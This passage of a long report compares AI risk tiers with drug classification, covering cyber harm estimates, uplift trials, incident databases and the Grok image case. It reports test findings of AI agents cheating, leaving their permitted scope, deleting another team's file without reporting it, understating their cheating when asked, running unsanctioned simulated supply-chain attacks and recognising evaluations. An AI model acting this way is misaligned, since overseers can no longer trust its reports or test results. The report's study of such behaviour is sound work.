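| Public service | 2.3 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public service with safety filters | 1.3 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The added harm from public access stays above $1 billion in every column, even with a baseline 30 times lower. With the FBI figure, though, it is only slightly above $1 billion, and would fall to almost exactly that amount if defences also prevented 75% of the common crimes.

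The result for vetted users depends much more on the release factors. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting leaves 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 9% of the harm from the most sophisticated, who can pose as legitimate customers. They cite no source for these percentages and describe them as targets for an audit. They calculate that a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion.

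### The threshold they propose

After these calculations, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on capability. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model, given a fixed amount of computation, completed the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had done so even once. Higher thresholds would follow for more advanced abilities.

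They say this rule would stand even if someone revised all the dollar figures, but those figures give it little support. The estimated harm is $55.9 billion for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two runs out of ten. It is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the attack, because the estimates for common crimes stay the same. If the limit is $1 billion, both models are about equally unacceptable for public release.

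The number of test runs also partly determines which models cross the threshold. Anterola and colleagues want the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, one success in ten runs is enough, because it puts the lower end at about 0.25%. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a 99% chance in a hundred.

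A shared rule would still fix an inconsistency. In April 2026 OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber risk, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but according to Anterola and colleagues it triggered nothing in Anthropic's safety policy, which had no cyber threshold at the time. Their rule would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

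### Biological weapons and automated research

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to produce any number. Cybercrime happens every day, so researchers can correct a wrong guess about it. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, or attempts at them. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

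Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. AI currently helps most with the stages that depend on information, while the physical ones remain difficult. Anterola and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker must complete every stage. But an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If there are three, and each has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Expected harm can also rise sharply while an attack remains very unlikely. If AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 50% to 100%, it doubles both the chance of the whole attack and the expected casualties, even if the chance only goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

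They describe what a threshold would need but don't set one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and the rule would apply if the simulated increase in the chance of success passed a limit fixed in advance, perhaps a doubling. AI would also have to help with the difficult physical stages. Nobody has yet published suitable estimates for those stages.

AI that automates AI research could make many other dangers worse without leading to one particular harm, so Anterola and colleagues base its threshold on the speed of progress instead. The threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They derived it from the companies' policies. OpenAI's refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting "several months", and Anthropic's to a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues take to last a year. Three months at five times the normal speed produces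 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual, and a year at double speed also produces 12 extra months' worth.

The rule was tested on Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of about 44 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier rate of about 16, not enough to cross the threshold. The rule detects a speed-up only after it has happened, and it can't show whether AI caused it or the company bought more computers. It also doesn't measure harm. It resembles a drug law that puts a substance in a higher class because its use is spreading quickly, which may be a sensible precaution when nobody knows how harmful the substance is.

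### How wide a tier would have to be

If an estimate of a model's expected harm could be wrong by a factor of *k* in either direction, the model is sure to be in the right tier only if the estimate is at least *k* times the tier's lower border and at most 1/*k* of its upper border. No estimate can meet both conditions unless the upper border is at least *k*² times the lower one. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the upper border must be at least nine times the lower one. If they could be wrong by a factor of ten, it must be at least 100 times the lower one.

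The cyber example gives some idea of how large the errors are likely to be. If the baseline is $100 billion and defences prevent 75% of the common crimes, public access adds about $6 billion of harm. If the baseline is $1 trillion and existing attackers benefit from AI too, it adds about $330 billion, some 54 times as much. All these errors are unlikely to occur together, but the range leaves out others. For example, Anterola and colleagues used a 60% chance that an attack on a large company succeeds, but they also got an estimate of 8.4%, about a seventh as high, by multiplying the chances of the separate steps. They don't resolve the discrepancy.

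A tier from $5 billion to $500 billion would contain that range, but it would also contain the central estimates for Mythos Preview as a public service, the same model with downloadable weights, GPT-5.5, and a model that fails the network test completely. A tier wide enough to allow for the errors therefore can't separate the models and release conditions that regulators most want to tell apart. Vetted access, at $0.32 billion, would fall in the tier below, but only because of the release factors, which are the least supported numbers in the calculation.

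Safety buffers put fewer dangerous models in a low tier but more harmless ones in a high tier, and they don't improve the estimates themselves. If the limit is $1 billion and the estimate could be five times too low, a regulator could require stronger safeguards from $200 million upwards. Vetted access to Mythos Preview would then no longer pass.

Expressing the tiers as a share of existing harm might be a better way to narrow them. The added harm from public access to Mythos Preview is 13.6% of the baseline, whether the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion, because the estimate scales with the baseline. Without that source of error, the high estimate is only about five times the low one. But a regulator using this method would tolerate more harm as crime increased. This method also wouldn't work for biological attacks, where the baseline is close to zero and any increase would be an enormous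 percentage.

### Why publish numbers this uncertain

The best argument for these estimates is that other people can see the assumptions and correct them. If a company says that its model would not "significantly" increase cybercrime, nobody can prove it wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if the company predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, somebody can go back and find the mistake. They tested this on a small scale by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a security expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and one risk model, but the reviewer could hardly have caught such changes if the estimates had been given in words instead of numbers.

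Anterola and colleagues predict a 13.6% increase in a total that researchers can't estimate to within a factor of ten, so the change would be much harder to notice than a tenfold increase. Measuring losses in the same way every year would help, since a survey that always misses half of all crimes can still show a trend. But cybercrime also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI, so a prediction this small could be badly wrong for years before anyone could tell.

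The inputs are easier to check than the total. An auditor could measure how often a company's identity checks let impostors through, how often users get around the model's refusals and how often thieves take over customers' accounts. If the audit found that 5% of the exposure remained after vetting, not the 1.5% used in the calculation, the estimate for vetted access would rise to about $3.4 billion and the model would need stricter controls.

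Publishing the inputs also makes it harder for a company to choose convenient ones. A developer could cut the estimate by $9.6 billion by assuming that its model would increase phishing attempts by 10% instead of 20%. If the calculation were published, a rival or a regulator could find that assumption and ask for the evidence.

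## What can be tested before release

Most of the drugs that Nutt's panels scored had been in use for decades, so the experts could draw on records of deaths and hospital admissions. A drug that first appeared last year has few such records, and an unreleased AI model has none, but somebody still has to choose a category for each. Governments have made such early decisions about drugs for more than 50 years, so there is some evidence on how often those decisions are wrong.

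### Judging a new drug by its relatives

Ethylbromazolam, a sedative, began turning up in street drugs in Britain and abroad in 2025. In April 2026 the ACMD advised ministers to put it in Class C. In the letter accompanying its *Ethylbromazolam* (2026), the council conceded that it had "limited direct evidence" of what the drug does to people who misuse it. It relied mostly on the drug's chemistry. Ethylbromazolam is a benzodiazepine closely related to bromazolam, which Britain already controls, so the council expected it to do about as much harm as the benzodiazepines in Class C.

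Comparing a new drug with chemically similar ones is a reasonable way to start. Benzodiazepines work mainly by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells, and a laboratory can check whether a new compound acts on the same receptor before many people have taken it. But chemical similarity predicts the kind of effect better than its strength. Carfentanil is a close relative of fentanyl but about 100 times as potent, so a dealer who measured it out like fentanyl would kill customers. The comparison with bromazolam is also uncertain because the ACMD describes the evidence for that drug's euphoric and sedative effects as anecdotal.

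Early deaths are hard to interpret too. Toxicologists had found ethylbromazolam in blood and urine from people whose deaths seemed to involve drugs. These people had taken it, but something else they took may have killed them. The ACMD also warns that laboratories may not look for a new drug until its dangers are better known, so the first counts are probably too low. The council didn't have to settle how many deaths the drug had caused, because its legal duty extends to drugs that merely seem capable of causing a social problem.

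The ACMD also wanted ethylbromazolam in Schedule 1 of the Misuse of Drugs Regulations, a separate list for drugs with no recognised medical use. Researchers need a Home Office licence to work with anything on that list. Scheduling the drug this way makes it harder to study, so a mistake in the decision could take a long time to discover.

### Provisional classes

Since 2011 British ministers have also had a quicker option, the *temporary class drug order*. They can use it on a drug outside the three classes if people seem to be misusing it or seem likely to, and the misuse could be harmful. The order lasts up to a year. Dealers face up to 14 years in prison, as they would for a Class B or C drug, but possessing the drug for personal use is not an offence.

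Ministers first used the power in April 2012, on methoxetamine, which dealers had promoted as a safer substitute for ketamine. The ACMD studied it during the year and recommended Class B, where it was placed in February 2013. Ketamine was still in Class C, so for more than a year methoxetamine was in a stricter class than the drug it imitated. The extra year helped the council assess methoxetamine but did not keep the classes consistent.

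If a temporary order works, fewer people take the drug, so doctors see fewer of the injuries that would show how dangerous it is. Laboratory research can continue, though, and it may provide most of the evidence a council gains by waiting.

### How often early decisions looked wrong

Two of the three critics of Nutt's ranking also studied the results of early decisions on new drugs. Coulson and Caulkins (2012), in *Scheduling of Newly Emerging Drugs*, identified 63 substances that had emerged since 1971, including everything that the United Nations, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand had added to its most restrictive schedule. They recorded whether, when and how each jurisdiction had controlled each substance, and which decisions had drawn substantial criticism.

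They considered at most seven of the 63 American decisions to be possible errors. Arguably, no more than one was a serious false alarm and no more than one a serious miss. Results elsewhere were broadly similar. They also found that temporary bans that delayed the final decision by 12 to 18 months sometimes let officials draw on much more research. Britain's one-year limit is at the short end of that range.

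This error rate is surprisingly low, given how little officials usually know about a new drug. But Coulson and Caulkins judged the decisions by the aims of the international treaties, which balance medical benefits against the risk of abuse. Many critics of the MDMA decision, for example, object to those aims because they give no weight to recreational or religious use. Broad agreement between countries is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States often acted first and the treaties push other governments toward the same decisions.

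False alarms may also be harder to detect than misses. If a government fails to control a dangerous drug, deaths make the mistake obvious, but if it bans a mild one, few people take it legally and few researchers study it, so nobody finds out how mild it was. The count of seven could therefore be too low, mostly because of bans that nobody has had reason to question. Deciding whether to control a drug is also easier than comparing its harm with that of 19 others.

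### New Zealand's test of low risk

New Zealand tried to make manufacturers produce the missing evidence. Under its Psychoactive Substances Act 2013, a company that wanted to sell a new recreational drug had to show a regulator that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm to users. Before the Act, governments mostly had to identify each new drug and show some reason to ban it. The law let dozens of existing products stay on sale while the government set up the full approval process. It did not apply to alcohol or tobacco, which would have had difficulty meeting the low-risk standard.

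No product had won full approval a decade later. In May 2014, after reports of harm and complaints about the shops, Parliament withdrew the interim approvals. It also barred the regulator from accepting animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, although tests done abroad could still be used as evidence that it was unsafe. Companies could hardly give an unknown compound to people without first testing it on animals, so they had no realistic way to meet the standard.

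The law was meant to create a regulated market, but in practice it was a ban. A rule requiring AI developers to prove their models safe before release would have the same result if no test could show that a model's risk is low. If the regulator accepted a weak test, the rule would let nearly every model through.

### What a capability test measures

The nearest AI equivalent to trying a compound on a receptor is a *capability evaluation*, in which testers give a model tasks and record which ones it completes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a demanding one in December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. The network had no deliberately planted weaknesses, so a model had to find its own way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's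 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Twelve successes in a row leave little doubt that the model has the ability. If its true success rate were 77% or lower, the chance of such a run would be less than 5%. But AISI switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Switching them off was the right way to measure a hazard, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model. However, the score doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get past the safeguards, or how much their victims would lose. It helps estimate only one part of expected harm, the chance that an attempt against a network like this one succeeds.

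The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from an industry body, acknowledges that capability thresholds may miss how people use a system after release, but calls them an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds. That is reasonable for a company that has to decide this month. But a regulator that adopts capability thresholds should state that it is ranking models by hazard.

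A test also stops being informative once models complete all of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research had reached this point. Zero Energy is close to it. OpenAI's models went from complete failure on Zero Energy to almost complete success in one generation, so the test could separate those two generations but can't show how much more dangerous a later model is. Drug panels don't have this problem, because they score every drug against the worst one.

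Scores can also be too high because a model cheated. The US standards agency NIST describes one form, "solution contamination", in which a model finds the answer in information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. In July 2026 AISI reported on cheating in its own cyber tests, which it defined as leaving the permitted scope or taking a prohibited action. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and they acknowledged it less than half the time when AISI asked them afterwards. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model could miss cases.

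A model that cheats on a test has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. In a cyber test, though, breaking out of the permitted area may itself be a dangerous skill, so discarding runs in which a model does this could understate the hazard.

### Trials with people

Capability tests usually leave out the human user. Uplift trials include users by comparing how people perform with and without a model. The best-known trials are in biology, where a model that answers difficult questions might or might not help a beginner do anything dangerous.

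Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had the model, without its safeguards, averaged 63%. Each group had only roughly ten people or fewer, and someone with a good plan would still have much to do to produce a weapon.

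*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger trial, conducted in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 beginners attempted a series of practical tasks. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

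The trial shows that access to the models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, as some people had feared it would. But it was too small to prove that the models were harmless. The percentages amount to only about four people in one group and five in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

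By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that, in work done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The most plausible explanation is that models helped people far more with information than with handling equipment. A regulator who saw only the computer results would put the same generation of models in a much higher tier than one who saw only the laboratory results.

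Results from these trials also go out of date quickly. By the time the laboratory results appeared, developers had already released better models. A drug is still the same molecule when a slow trial ends, but by the end of an eight-week trial of an AI model, most users may have stopped using that model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement from October 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has strong biological safeguards partly because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", but he gives no figures.

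### When nobody can rule out the hazard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. These included filters against help with biological weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. The company said it applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology two months later, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

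A model's tier can depend on which way the burden of proof runs. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a beginner's chance of success, and its only evidence is the pooled result of the laboratory trial. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 2, so the company can't rule out a doubling. It also includes 1, so the company can't show any improvement. The model goes in the high tier if the policy requires ruling out a doubling, which is *precautionary placement*, and in the low tier if the policy requires evidence of a doubling before adding safeguards.

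The case for precaution is that failing to safeguard a dangerous model can cost far more than safeguarding a safe one. If the safeguards cost £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. No trial with ten people in each group could bring the probability that low. With stakes like these, a small trial can justify ranking a model as more harmful, but it is rarely enough to justify keeping a low ranking.

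The ACMD reasons similarly about new benzodiazepines, but its precaution does more harm if it is wrong. Putting a drug in Class C lets courts send people to prison. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some legitimate questions from biologists, but most customers could use the model as before. Precaution is easier to defend when the higher tier imposes only a mild burden, and it would be harder to defend if the tier meant keeping a model off the market.

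Precaution also makes tiers less informative. If developers place models in a tier because they can't exclude a hazard, the tier will contain both models known to be dangerous and models that nobody has tested well enough. Readers can't tell the two apart, just as they can't tell why a drug is in Class A. Developers could avoid this with little effort by marking such placements as provisional, as a temporary class order does, and stating what evidence would end them.

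### Testing how a model behaves

A model might be able to break into a network but never do so unless somebody asks. Testers therefore also measure *propensity*, which is how often a model does something harmful without being told to. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of propensity tests and of how well models resist misuse. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out a task by themselves over many steps) cheat on ordinary tasks.

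*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

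The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with some from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
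| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least on this benchmark, but it also broke into AISI's simulated network in all 12 tests. It would be in the bottom tier if models were ranked by this benchmark and in the top tier if they were ranked by capability. Either placement is reasonable, because the network tests are more useful to somebody worried about criminals, while a company choosing an agent to manage its files would learn more from the benchmark.

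The small differences near the top of the table mean little, since a rate of 0.8% probably reflects only a handful of runs. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. But the score is a simple average over scenarios, so a trivial shortcut counts the same as deleting a colleague's work. It is also a rate per task, so it doesn't reflect how much each model is used. If people gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks a day and Gemini 3.8 Flash 10,000, and both cheated at the tested rates, Astra would cheat 8,000 times a day and Flash 6,280 times, even though Astra's rate is much lower.

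A different test of behaviour can also give a less favourable result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) describes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. The testers asked the model only to complete a cyber exercise, then watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by compromising software that other people install. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk, and the testers had again turned off the filters meant to block such attacks. The newer version may have improved, or the two tests may measure different habits, which a single propensity score would hide.

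An AI model, unlike a drug, may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured rate of bad behaviour will be too low, and repeating the test won't correct the error.

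Developers can cause a similar error without meaning to. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train on them, though a model could still learn what such tests generally look like.

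### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A company can combine many imperfect tests into one argument about risk. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere without Anthropic noticing is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one, and they concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each of the four alone would make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

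Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If the four were independent and each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if test recognition could have misled Anthropic about earlier models as well as the current one, some of that evidence would fail for the same reason. Anthropic's list of limitations to its argument includes the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes.

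Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

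This agreement is more worrying than the headline implies. A low rating based on limited capability no longer holds once capability grows, and by METR's account the methods that should then replace it are not ready. The equivalent for drugs would be a council that rates a compound as low risk because current batches are weak, but cannot reliably measure the strength of the next one.

It can be hard to tell even whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic gave METR far more data for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Even months later, two organisations with much of the same evidence could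 still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Which parts of harm a developer can know in advance

Pre-release tests are best at measuring what a model can do. If a model completes a task without cheating, that is good evidence that it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a more skilled tester or a user with better tools might have succeeded. The tests can therefore establish a minimum level of hazard but not a reliable maximum.

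Developers can also test safeguards, but the risk implied by the result depends on how users behave. Gray Swan found that 2.9% of attempts to get GPT-6.2 Astra to help with biological weapons got past its safeguards. If every attempt were independent, somebody who tried 50 times would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban a persistent user, so the true figure could be much lower. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how persistent attackers are and how quickly the developer catches them.

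Safeguards may also fail in use in ways that no test predicted. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's filters for chemical and biological risks had a gap that lasted 11 months before the company noticed it. Anthropic revised its assessment of the earlier risk as a result. The filter could still have passed a release-day test perfectly on the traffic it was meant to cover.

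Before release, evaluators can only forecast how many people will use a system, what share of them will want to do harm and how their victims will respond. They can also only forecast harms that build up slowly, such as loss of skill among people who rely on the system. New Zealand's regulator would have faced the same limit if any company had run a trial, because testing a drug on a few hundred volunteers for a few weeks can't show how ten years of use affects users' livers or the towns they live in.

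Regulators can learn some of this before general release by making a product's first category provisional. A developer might offer a model to vetted users for several months and measure how they use it and how often the safeguards fail before applying for a lower category. This resembles a temporary class order, except that it allows some use and so produces evidence that would be hard to collect under a ban. It works only while the developer hosts the model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

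## Records of harm after release

Once a drug is in wide use, researchers can judge it by records of harm as well as by its chemical relatives. In England and Wales, coroners investigate suspected drug deaths, toxicologists identify what was in the blood, and statisticians count the death certificates that mention each substance. Hospitals record overdoses, clinics record who comes for treatment, and surveys estimate how many people take each drug. All of these sources have gaps. Household surveys, for example, miss many heroin users because they don't reach people in hostels or prison. But together the sources identify the substance and give an estimate of how many people use it, so researchers can calculate a rate of harm. Statisticians also know how often other people die, which provides a baseline. Nutt and colleagues could therefore check their scores for deaths against recorded deaths.

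AI systems have records of harm too, some of them very large. But most are collections of news stories, which rarely give the number of users or a baseline and sometimes don't name the system.

### How the databases gather cases

Contributors send reports of harm to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors check them and group reports of the same event. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human editors and had collected more than 4,500 reports by 2025.

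Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work in *RiskNet*. They combined about 683 million news items with the two databases and a purchased collection of 2.98 million negative stories about AI from China. Software filtered the news for AI terms, and a language model then picked out 777,100 reports of AI risk. Many of these only discussed a danger, but 264,776 described a specific event, and these were grouped into 54,386 incidents.

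The total depends heavily on how reports are grouped into incidents. A report can join an incident only if a classifier matches it with every report already there. When Zhang and colleagues tried a looser rule that required only a chain of matches, more than 260,000 reports ended up in one incident. The strict rule tends to split single incidents into several, and in a test on 351 known incidents it produced 476. If it splits incidents at that rate everywhere, the total should be nearer 40,000 than 54,386.

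Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC with a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. RiskNet has six times as many, although its data stop in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked for incidents, because two thirds of RiskNet's event reports come from the purchased Chinese collection. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their counts as a full measure of the harm AI does.

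### What developers and researchers leave out

Even a partial record can suggest which harms people have failed to anticipate. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the 869 incidents with risks predicted by researchers and by developers. The researchers' predictions came from the MIT Risk Repository, which listed 967 risks. The developers' predictions came from model cards, the documents they publish alongside a model. About 460,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a card, but only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. The other sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Rao and colleagues used an AI model to sort these mentions and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, five of which appear below.

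| Kind of harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| False information | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories are discrimination and toxic content, and technical failures. Together they made up about 81% of the developers' mentions and 51% of the incidents.

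Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and false information. Developers' gap on malicious use is hard to justify, since fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. The case against researchers is weaker because their figure for malicious use is not far below the incident figure, and a list of possible risks isn't a forecast of how often each will happen.

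The columns also have faults. Developers often copy their cards from one another, and Rao and colleagues counted every copy, so a few popular cards may account for much of the first column. The AI model's sorting matched human labels for only about 84% of the risks sampled. Social and economic harms build up slowly and are hard to trace, so fewer news stories cover them. The 4% in the last column may reflect this sparse coverage more than the damage these harms do.

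### What companies tell their investors

Companies presumably know more than journalists about what their systems have done, so their disclosures might fill some gaps. In the United States, listed companies must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used AI models to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they could check filings from both before and after.

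In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. In 45% it disclosed the risk both times, and in 5% only afterwards. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, disclosed the type of risk behind an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind changes to Google's search that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

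These figures overstate how much companies disclose, because a vague sentence about AI going wrong could count as disclosure. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. But disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Still, the filings were never meant to record harm, and they do it poorly. A company doesn't need to report a harm that costs it nothing. The filings also leave out the companies involved in most incidents, since 6,771 of the 9,001 had no link to a company registered with the American regulator. OpenAI, which was not registered, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

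A regulator who used disclosures to place AI systems in tiers would also penalise companies for being candid. Tesla had warned of the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, and Meta before 41%. These percentages measure how often each company's warnings matched its incidents, not how much harm its systems did.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

The sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are among the best-documented AI harms. Grok has an account on the social network X, where anyone could ask it to alter a photograph. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. On 8 January, X restricted image-making on the account to paying users. Later that month, it blocked requests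 for images of real people in revealing clothing.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the pictures for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a separate estimate, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the sample figures behind it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) adds an analysis by the group AI Forensics and a figure from X.

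| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by AI models, with some checked by hand | 1.8 million sexualised images of women, at least 41% of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 3.0 million sexualised images, 65% of about 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | more than half showed people in minimal clothing |
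| X | posts it removed after reports from users in Canada, up to 6 March | 126 |

Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the two largest figures, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a share accurate to within about one percentage point. The definitions differ, though, since the newspaper counted only women, while the Center counted men, women and children and included people in underwear or swimwear. The newspaper also meant its estimate to be conservative. Sampling error matters more for the rarest and worst images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000, but with sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

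Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined consent. Yet the AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Anyone who takes figures from the monitor would repeat this mistake.

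The figure of 126 is low mainly because it depends on complaints. If only 1% of the 3 million images had involved people in Canada, X would have removed about one in 240 of those images. The Canadian regulator also asked xAI for a breakdown of the harmful images made with its separate Grok app and website, but the company replied that it had no reliable way to produce one. The regulator found that both companies had broken privacy law, but took no position on how many images there were.

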